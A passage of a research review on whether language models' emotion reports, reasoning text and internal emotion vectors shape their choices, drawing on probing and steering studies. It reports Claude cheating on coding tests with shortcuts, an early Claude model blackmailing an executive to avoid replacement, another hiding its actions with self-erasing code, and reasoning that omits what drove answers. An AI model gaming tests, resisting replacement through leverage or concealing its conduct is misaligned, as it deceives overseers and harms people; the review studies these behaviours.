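The rating has no effect on punishment here, but the analysis would give *a* = 1 and *b* = −var(*Z*) / (var(*Z*) + var(*ε*)). If the variance of *Z* is three times that of the noise, *ab* is −0.75. The total effect of fairness is −1, so the analysis would wrongly attribute three quarters of it to the rating. That share approaches 100% as the noise approaches zero.

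For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning they write before replying could be *Z*. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained more words for anger and disgust when it went on to punish. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that emotion guides the choice. They may be right, but a model that has already reached a decision to punish an unfair split in its reasoning can then write both a negative rating and that decision without the rating affecting the decision.

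### Asking compared with not asking

The agents also played the same 60 rounds without being asked about their feelings, and they punished less often. The last column of the table gives the odds of punishing with the request divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of punishments per acceptance. The other columns come from rounds with ratings and cover only unfair splits.

| | Unfair splits punished | Correlation of valence with punishment | Effect of fairness through valence (*ab*) | Odds of punishing when asked, relative to not asked |
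|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | −0.19 | −0.028 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 82% | −0.73 | −0.078 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | −0.62 | −0.018 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −0.44 | −0.005 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | −0.10 | −0.003 | 170 |

Asking for an emotion first roughly doubled the odds in both o3-mini and people, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.73). The comparison is loose because the people in this part of the study saw splits that left the second player with 10% to 23% of the money, while the models saw splits that left 33% to 50%.

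Asking for feelings did change the models' choices, but the two prompts differed in more than the ratings. Only the prompt with ratings told the model to reply "based on your true feelings". Its sample reply gave a valence of −33, a decision to punish, and then a valence of 24, the same pattern the researchers later found in three of the four models. The other prompt's sample reply also showed a decision to punish, but it included no ratings. Any of these differences could have affected the choice, and so could the knowledge that a second rating was coming.

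In the table, GPT-3.5 had the weakest correlation between its ratings and punishment and by far the largest response to being asked for a rating, while o3-mini had the strongest correlation and the smallest response. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the effect depended on what the model wrote in its rating. Four models are too few to settle this, and the odds ratios are rough. A second analysis gives an odds ratio of 48 for GPT-3.5 and an implausible one of nearly 500 million for DeepSeek-V3, which accepted so few unfair splits when asked that the ratio is hard to estimate. The two reasoning models still responded least in that analysis. The rating could also affect the choice without correlating strongly with it. GPT-3.5 gave negative ratings even to fair splits, and a rating that is almost always negative could push a model towards punishing in every round.

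Writing any two numbers before choosing might change the choice, whether or not they describe an emotion. An arithmetic control could have ruled this out, but Liu and colleagues report results from one only for people, although a figure caption describes a version of the prompt for models. People who rated their feelings punished more than they had beforehand, while people who solved sums and clicked the answers on a similar grid did not. The direct comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.0004 suggests. Its 1,418 degrees of freedom are consistent with treating ten choices from each of 142 people as 1,420 independent observations.

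Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' decisions may come from "an intermediate emotional state". Even if asking for an emotion changes the decisions, the comparison can't show that such a state influenced them when nobody asked for one. The question may even help to produce the state that the rating describes.

### Separating the request from the order

To separate the effect of being asked for a report from the effect of writing it, an experiment needs a third condition, in which the model knows it will have to report something but chooses first. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included this condition, but asked for reasons instead of emotions. Three open models answered as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. They said whether they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles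 from home, and how they would vote on it. Each model gave only a choice, a choice followed by a brief reason, or a brief reason followed by a choice. The 90 matched sets of prompts, with four answers in each, gave 360 comparisons per format.

Compared with asking for only a choice, asking for a reason after the choice changed 1.4% of Gemma 3's answers, 3.6% of Qwen 2.5's and 20.6% of Phi-4's. Asking for the reason before the choice changed 35.3%, 20.6% and 29.7%. Each run was a new random draw, so some answers would have changed anyway, which may explain much of Phi-4's instability. Random variation can't explain Gemma's changes, because every answer that Gemma changed after writing a reason became less supportive.

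It is less clear how the reasons changed the choices. All three models mentioned distance more often when the reason came first, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. But Gemma's choices changed the most despite the smallest increase, and Phi-4's moved in both directions almost equally. Cai and colleagues don't claim that the content of the reasons caused the changes. A one-word emotion gives a model far less to build on than a written reason, so its effect could be much smaller.

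Order made little difference in another task, described in *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), where models selected passages as evidence and wrote an explanation in a specified language. Whether models selected the evidence before or after writing the explanation, they chose mostly the same passages. The average Jaccard index was 0.87, meaning that on average 87% of the passages chosen in either order were chosen in both. According to the paper, the language instruction influences the whole reply from the start, so it affects the evidence even when the evidence comes first. An instruction to report an emotion could work the same way and still have some influence on the decision when the emotion field comes after it.

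*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that asking for explanations can also change risky choices. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most conversational models chose more like an idealised rational agent. Four of the seven reasoning models barely changed, even when they had to explain the mathematics, possibly because these models write out their working anyway and the request adds little. The same might be true of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the punishment game.

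Asking for a confidence score before or after the answer changes what the score can estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone, from the chance that the answer it has just written is correct, estimated from the question, the model's working and its answer. Scores given after answering can use more information, and in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) they were usually somewhat more accurate, especially in mathematics. Training can apparently remove much of this difference. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), scores from models trained to give the score first separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as scores from answer-first methods.

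Those comparisons concern how good the score is, not whether giving it changes the answer. But the distinction in *CALIBER* also applies to emotions. When the model writes CAUTIOUS before the decision, the label can describe the situation or what the model is inclined to do, but after STOP it can also describe having stopped. Swapping the fields may therefore change the label's meaning as well as its influence.

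### Replacing what the model wrote

A more direct test is to write the first field for the model and let it continue, which developers call prefilling. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, did something similar with models that turn camera images into driving or robot actions. Such a model usually writes its reasoning first, then generates the action from that reasoning, the image and the prompt. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version without changing the image or the model. The F1 score for navigation, which penalises both wrong commands and missed ones, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

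So text placed before an action can strongly affect it, even when the model still has a view of the road. The result doesn't show how much the model's own reasoning usually affects its actions, because a model may follow bad directions that it would never have written itself.

Lin and colleagues also reversed the order, having the model choose an action before explaining it. In both driving and robotics, these decide-then-explain models did better than the reason-first models and models that gave no reasoning. But the reason-first models had been trained to choose actions after reading reasoning, while the decide-then-explain models had been trained to choose them from the image and prompt alone. Lin and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a test of order alone.

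Their measure of how much the reasoning matters would also work for emotion labels. It takes the log-probability of the correct action after the model's reasoning and subtracts the log-probability of the same action after meaningless filler of equal length. For the slot machine, one could take the log-probability of STOP after a prefilled CAUTIOUS and subtract its log-probability after a prefilled CURIOUS in the same context. A difference near zero would mean that choosing one word over the other hardly changed the probability of STOP.

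### Ratings and choices in separate prompts

If feelings guide a model's choices even when no one asks about them, ratings of those feelings from one set of prompts might help predict choices in another. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. In a separate task, the models chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble over similar sums.

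When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of nine chat-style models rated their emotions as more intense overall for gains than for equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash's intensity ratings were about four times as high for small gains as for small losses. Choices based on these ratings would strongly favor a coin toss for equal stakes, but the models' actual choices showed little of this asymmetry. Most models followed expected value closely, and when the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, they usually took the sure amount.

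Marks and Vollberg then tried to predict choices from each simulated participant's own ratings. In the two models they tested most fully, this worked no better than the best prediction from the sums of money, except when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier answers. Even then, the ratings did no better than predictions from money fitted separately to each simulated participant.

This is evidence against the idea that the ratings reveal stable feelings that guide all the model's choices. Feelings could still play a part, because the ratings changed with the context. When the two models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. A choice also puts outcomes side by side, so those ratings may be the fairer comparison. But if ratings are proportional to money, choosing by feeling and choosing by money lead to the same choices, so this test can't distinguish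 between them.

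## Is the choice already settled before the model writes its reasons?

A model that writes CAUTIOUS and then STOP may have been likely to choose STOP as soon as it finished processing the prompt, and CAUTIOUS may just be a word that fits that choice. The same problem arises with reasoning models, which often write hundreds of words of working before they act. Their choice may already have been likely before the working began, although readers naturally assume that the working produced it.

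Researchers test whether the choice is already settled by fitting a probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and measuring how well it predicts the eventual choice. The usual score is AUROC. For a choice about whether to stop, AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random run that ended in STOP above a random run that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

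A high AUROC can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations also contain information about the prompt, and the prompt alone may predict the choice. For Dubedy's slot machine, a classifier given only the persona could rank Rich rounds as the most likely to end in STOP, then Middle, then Poor. Based on the stop counts estimated earlier, it would have an AUROC of about 0.95 without access to GPT-4.1's activations. A probe therefore needs a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words of the prompt but not the activations. If the probe does no better than the baseline, it may only be picking up features of the prompt.

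### Two studies with opposite answers

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or respond without one. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, the right response might be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing details or admit that no tool can help. The second, from the BFCL benchmark, mixed requests that a tool could handle with requests that no available tool fitted. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline.

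Mendi and Bent (*Why2Speak*, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B conversations between several people and had it decide whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe that predicted the decision from the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words. That difference is negligible given the uncertainty in both figures. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. By that point the model may have written down its conclusion, so the probe could partly be detecting that text.

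Mendi and Bent report an AUROC of 0.997 at the same position, the end of the prompt, for a model that answers without reasoning. This figure and the one with reasoning seem to come from different models, so the difference between them is weak evidence that reasoning postpones the decision. The 0.997 is for what the paper calls the direct classifier, apparently a copy of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent trained further to give its decision immediately. With reasoning switched off, the original model chose to speak almost every time, which would leave very few silent cases for training a probe. A score near 1 is also unsurprising when the model writes its decision immediately after the prompt.

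### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. It is often plain from the prompt whether a tool fits a request, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes finer judgement. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool, meaning that it got the task wrong without one. At the end of the prompt, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need, and the smallest made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. So a probe can score about as well as those of Esakkiraja and colleagues by detecting what the situation requires, whatever the model goes on to do. Esakkiraja and colleagues did train their probes on the models' actual choices, but those choices are hard to separate from what the situation requires when a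 model usually chooses correctly.

The missing baseline also matters because the BFCL test joins two collections of requests, so a probe may score well by recognising which collection a request came from. Mendi and Bent found that mixing sources inflated their early scores in this way, so they compared conversations of the same type.

Training is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two reasoning results, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family. It may still contribute, because developers commonly train models to call tools but rarely train them to judge when to interrupt. Training probably matters more for the 0.997 result, if that model was trained to give this exact decision without reasoning.

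The low early score in *Why2Speak* doesn't rule out an early decision either. Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline when they used complete conversations instead of the short reconstructed ones behind the main result. A simple probe can also miss information that is present. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes did little better than chance at predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded.

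Boppana and colleagues also found that how early the answer could be predicted depended on the difficulty of the question. On general-knowledge questions, their probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from early in the reasoning, well before another model reading the same text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five smaller chat models. Before any reasoning, their probes scored at least 0.98 on tasks that involved spotting anachronisms or judging whether behaviour is acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most. A slot-machine round with an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk looks more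 like the easy questions.

### An early leaning can still change

Even when a probe of early activations almost perfectly predicts the answer a model would normally give, different reasoning text can still change that answer. In the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a row of dots, and only 2% to 14% of the answers changed, which is consistent with the answers being settled in advance. But when they replaced it with slightly altered reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% changed.

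Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how a model's choice developed as it reasoned. gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid, collect a key and get through a locked door. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. By the final quarter it was 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

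In 753 cases the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, and in all but one its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced moves followed the transplanted text. So a model can settle on a choice long before it announces it, and still have used its earlier reasoning to get there.

In the tool-calling study, predictions made before the reasoning agreed with those made at its end a little over 80% of the time, so the model's leaning may also have reversed in up to a fifth of cases. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example in which Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Of six runs that eventually answered "drive", five appeared to lean towards "walk" beforehand. This evidence is preliminary because the method for interpreting the activations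 passed a basic check with one wording of its question and failed with another.

The content of the reasoning made some difference for Mendi and Bent's model, too. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of its decisions, while cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7%, so keeping the first half preserved some decisions. But most of the disruption seems to have come from breaking the usual format, which made the model more likely to speak up.

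### Pushing on the leaning

Activation steering can test whether the leaning does anything. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over runs that led to a tool call, and subtracted the average over runs that didn't:

*v* = *μ*(tool) − *μ*(no tool).

Adding a multiple of *v* should push the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it should push the model away. The researchers tested this on 100 new examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The strongest setting flipped between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions (the paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%). A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

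Two other language models then acted as judges, comparing the reasoning with and without steering. The table counts the flips in which the steered model mainly invented support for the new choice, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. It includes only flips that both judges put in the same category.

| | Flipped to a tool call | Invented or dismissive reasoning | Flipped away from a tool call | Invented or dismissive reasoning |
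|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 58 of 58 | 49% | 0 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 37 of 38 | 26% | 2 of 13 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 18 of 18 | 11% | 0 of 9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 43 of 47 | 58% | 2 of 39 |

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. This resembles choice blindness in people, because the model produced reasons for a choice that an experimenter had caused.

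When the model was pushed away from a tool call, its reasoning looked quite different. Of the 88 flips in that direction, 61 mainly involved long hedging or visible wavering, and 23 involved a fluent argument for the new choice. A model that hedges for longer and then decides to ask for more details might have been swayed by the hedging, so the claim that reasoning merely justifies the flip is well supported only for flips towards a tool.

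It is also unclear whether the steering changed the early leaning, the reasoning, or the final choice directly, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and its decision. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering flipped 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. If the leaning at the end of the prompt fully settled the decision, one might expect similar rates. A cleaner test would change the activations only at the last prompt token.

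Cox and colleagues also steered their chat models throughout the response. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same size. One steered model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In such cases the written reasons didn't produce the answer. But in a check of the judge's labels for 200 steered responses, 108 responses had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so much of the steering had simply damaged the reasoning.

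On the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering worked barely better than a random push, even for anachronisms, where the early probe still scored above 0.9. Similarly, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe could detect faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, but that four attempts to use the signal to correct the mistakes failed. A leaning that a probe can read may have little effect on what the model does, or the researchers may have steered the model in the wrong way.

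### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer even when nobody alters the model's activations. The best-known early demonstration is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), in which models followed biasing cues in their prompts without mentioning them. Cox and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as "convincing but misleading".

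*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) reports that newer reasoning models mentioned such cues more often than ordinary chat models did, though the rate varied widely by type of cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Twelve open reasoning models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Hints that appealed to consistency were among the least acknowledged, at 35.5%. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had acknowledged as few as 25% of hints, and DeepSeek-R1 as few as 39%.

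A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when its later account leaves that influence out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The inserted thoughts strongly changed the answers, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed their influence in only 35.3% of cases when the thought was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme.

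### Emotion and confidence labels

An emotion label or confidence score can therefore appear before a decision and still result from the model already leaning towards that decision. A single word also gives the model far less opportunity to change its leaning than the hundreds of tokens in these experiments. If GPT-4.1 wrote CAUTIOUS before STOP, an early leaning towards STOP might well remain, although the word could still strengthen or weaken it.

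One could look for such a leaning in the slot-machine game by fitting a probe at the end of the prompt, using only data from the Middle persona, which often played and often stopped. The text-only baseline for the probe would need to include the balance and the run of wins and losses. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4.1 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights, but they could with an open model.

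Even if a model leans towards a choice early, that wouldn't mean it had already formed the label. Mendi and Bent sorted the reasons that Qwen3-8B gave for speaking into five categories, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. In 89 cases, the stated category differed from the one built into the conversation. Before the reasoning, a probe's prediction matched the stated category in 26% of these cases and the built-in one in 35%, which isn't a reliable difference. After the reasoning, it matched the stated category in 40% and the built-in one in 20%. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructed its stated reason while writing, and an emotion word could arise in the same way. The categories are shaky, though, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 38% of the time.

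## Do internal representations of emotion influence what a model chooses?

GPT-4.1 names an emotion when it writes CAUTIOUS. A model may also have an internal direction for caution, a pattern in its activations that gets stronger in text about careful people or risky situations. This direction can be active even when the model writes nothing about emotion. Researchers can therefore strengthen or weaken it, which is called steering, and see whether the model's choices change, without asking the model to report an emotion.

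Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using directions in the model's activations for 171 emotion concepts. They conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of emotion concepts lead it to write and act somewhat as a person feeling those emotions would. The term leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

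### Building an emotion vector

The researchers started from a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who experienced that emotion. This produced about 205,000 stories.

They then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations. Within each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then they averaged across all the stories for that emotion. Call the result *μ*(desperate). Subtracting the average over all the emotions gives the vector:

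*v*(desperate) = *μ*(desperate) − *μ*(all emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other irrelevant features, the researchers ran emotionally neutral text through the model and found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variation in its activations. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector.

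The same vector can be used as a probe, to measure how strongly a passage activates the concept, or to steer the model. The probe responds to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

Having a separate vector for each emotion doesn't show that Claude has separate emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that this inference relies on the view that each human emotion has its own reliable neural signature, which neuroscientists have seriously challenged. The method also averages the 1,200 stories, so it would yield one vector per word however much the stories differed. These are good reasons to be careful about calling the vectors emotions, but the vectors could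 still influence what Claude chooses.

### Choosing between activities

To test for that influence, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer. They used every pair from a list of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and counted the option Claude gave the higher probability as its choice.

They turned the results into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. An Elo score summarises many one-against-one results in a single number. On the usual scale, an activity with score *R*ₐ beats one with score *R*ᵦ with probability

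1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring option odds of ten to one. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity. They ignored the answer and measured the emotion vectors on the words that named the activity. An activity's Elo score correlated with activation of the "blissful" vector (0.71) and the "hostile" vector (−0.74). As with any probe, the vectors could just be responding to pleasant and unpleasant activities, which Claude likes or dislikes for other reasons.

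So they also steered the model, splitting the activities into two groups of 32 and adding an emotion vector to the words of the activities in only one group. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the usual Elo scale applies and a rival activity's score doesn't change, an activity that used to win half of its comparisons with that rival would now win 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile".

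The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preference before steering, the further it shifted preference when added, and in the same direction (r = 0.85). This is the most convincing part of the experiment. The added vectors were about half as large as the model's typical activations, and adding vectors that large can damage a model's processing. But general damage wouldn't make some vectors raise an activity's score and others lower it, in line with correlations measured beforehand.

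It is less clear what the steering changed. The researchers added the vector to the words of an option, so it may have altered how pleasant that option seemed, much as inserting the word "hostile" into its description might have. A mood, by contrast, would be present while considering both options, and adding the same vector to both might not have changed the choice. Claude also never had to do any of the activities, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe the results as self-reported preferences.

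### Cheating without visible emotion

A shorter account of the research, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes tests of Claude's behavior, including a set of programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists.

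The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure, spiked when Claude considered the shortcut, and faded once the tests passed. Steering showed that the vector also influenced what Claude did. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

Weakening the "calm" vector also led to more cheating, and Claude's text became agitated, with outbursts in capitals such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning seemed composed and methodical. The researchers knew that the "desperate" vector had contributed to the cheating because they had strengthened it, but someone reading only the text would have had no reason to suspect it.

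In these cases, the emotion expressed in the text did not match the internal representation that influenced the choice. But the cheating runs did not include a request for an emotion label. If asked, Claude might have picked DESPERATE from a list, although a label based on its composed reasoning would more likely have been something like ANALYTICAL.

Steering had similar effects in a test of blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant, learned that a company executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

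Other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Unpleasant emotions therefore don't all push the model towards misconduct, and the effect isn't always proportional to the amount added.

### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, rather than a lasting state, such as desperation, that Claude stays in for the rest of the conversation. The emotion may be someone else's. The vectors tend to reflect the user's fear while Claude reads a frightened message, and a character's emotions while it writes a story.

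Just before Claude replies, the emotion vectors partly reflect the tone of the coming reply, much as the early probes in the previous section could predict some decisions before any reasoning. The researchers tested eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one Claude should express, such as a nervous user who needs a calm answer. Vector activity at the last token before the reply correlated 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts are a small sample, though.

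Earlier emotion can still affect later text. In another test, a user said that married life had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The "happy" vector was higher throughout the description in the "really good" version, especially just before Claude's reply. A language model can also attend to activations from earlier tokens, so it could track an emotion without keeping it constantly active.

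An emotion label at the end of a reply may not reflect the representations that were active when the model made its decision. In the coding task, the "desperate" representation peaked when Claude considered cheating and subsided once the tests had passed. If someone had asked Claude for an emotion at that point, RELIEVED might have accurately described its current activations but been misleading about how it made the decision.

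### An emotion or a situation?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the model may represent the situation, and that the "desperate" vector picks up only the part of that representation that overlaps with emotional language. The representation might include how constrained the model is, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo what it does. A programmer who has failed every test and can't find an honest solution, for example, has few options left, and stories about people in that position are often about desperation. If this is right, steering with "desperate" would work because it also makes the situation seem to have no way out.

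Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds it odd that positive emotions would accompany a failure, and thinks the vectors were responding to the change from having no way forward to having one.

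This episode doesn't separate the two explanations very well. People are often delighted with proofs that turn out to be wrong, because their delight depends on believing they have succeeded. An emotion that depended on the model's own assessment of its progress would follow the same course.

The report's experiments on destructive actions, such as carelessly deleting things, are harder to explain by emotion. Vectors for positive emotions made these actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them less common, but vectors for personality traits had a similar effect. The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors both made the model stop and think, although only paranoia is an emotional state. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a context that calls for care. The report also found that activity in the emotion probes correlated with the model's preferences mainly through arousal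 (0.35 to 0.43) and much less consistently through valence (−0.14 to 0.22). This does not fit well with the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in which pleasant emotions were associated with preferred activities.

Peiris also cites the model's composed tone while cheating as evidence against the emotional account, arguing that amplified desperation should produce visibly desperate behaviour. But a state can affect what a model does without affecting its tone, and the cheating did increase when desperation was amplified.

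Peiris proposes settling the question by looking at episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example by making its code erase itself. Anthropic examined these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate program finds by splitting activations into many components, without starting from a list of emotions. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. The report doesn't give emotion vector readings for these episodes. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were strong, they would be missing something important about the model's misconduct.

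A flat reading would be a serious problem for monitoring emotion vectors to catch misconduct. It would be weaker evidence about the coding tasks, because desperation could contribute to cheating even if emotion played no part in concealment. Peiris also suggests checking whether features associated with cheating become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time. If so, Peiris would conclude that desperation merely correlates with the situation. But signs of the situation should also appear first if the situation causes desperation and desperation causes cheating.

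A more direct test would remove the situation from the vector. Suppose *s* is a direction of length 1 for having few options left, built from text that describes such situations in neutral terms. The part of the "desperate" vector *v* that doesn't overlap with *s* is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v·s*)*s*.

If adding *v*′ increased cheating as much as adding *v*, the overlap with the situation would not explain the effect. Kocielnik and colleagues used this method on risk-taking, with directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". After they removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, so most of the apparent effect of risk-seeking came from those cues.

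Even that test might not settle which account is right. According to appraisal theory, a prominent account of human emotion that *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* draws on, emotions depend on how someone assesses a situation, including whether they can control it. If seeing no way out is part of desperation, then removing *s* also removes some of the desperation. The two accounts differ on what the vector represents, but on both, adding it changed how often Claude cheated.

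### Emotion directions against random ones

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered much smaller open models in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They tested 23 models with up to four billion parameters in seven games from economics, including the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and a sealed-bid auction. They placed the games in realistic scenarios, some from people's jobs and some from strategy games such as *Diplomacy*.

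One study used ordinary people's descriptions of events to find directions in a model's activations for anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. For anger, the researchers took the differences between the activations for angry events and those for all the other events, and used the main direction in which those differences varied. They added this direction to the activations at every token in the middle third of the model's layers.

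Let *y*₀ be the model's normal response in a game, *y*ₑ its response under steering, and *R* the distance between the lowest and highest responses allowed. The first score, the average of |*y*ₑ − *y*₀|/*R*, measures how far responses moved, whether up or down. The second, the average of *h*(*y*ₑ − *y*₀)/*R*, measures how far they moved in the direction the emotion moves people. Here *h* is +1 if the emotion raises people's responses in that game, −1 if it lowers them, and 0 if research gives no clear direction. Steering with random directions served as a comparison. The published scores, averaged over the 23 models, are as follows.

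| | Emotion directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in any direction, answering at once | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Movement in any direction, reasoning first | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Movement in the human direction, answering at once | 0.028 | −0.002 |
| Movement in the human direction, reasoning first | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Random directions moved the models' responses as far as emotion directions did, by about a quarter of the possible range. Most of the movement therefore comes from disturbing the model's activations at all, although Lin and colleagues describe the models as pervasively vulnerable to emotion. Of the 23 models, 18 moved more when they reasoned first. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning reinforces an emotional bias, but the average movement under random directions rose too, so the increase may have little to do with emotion.

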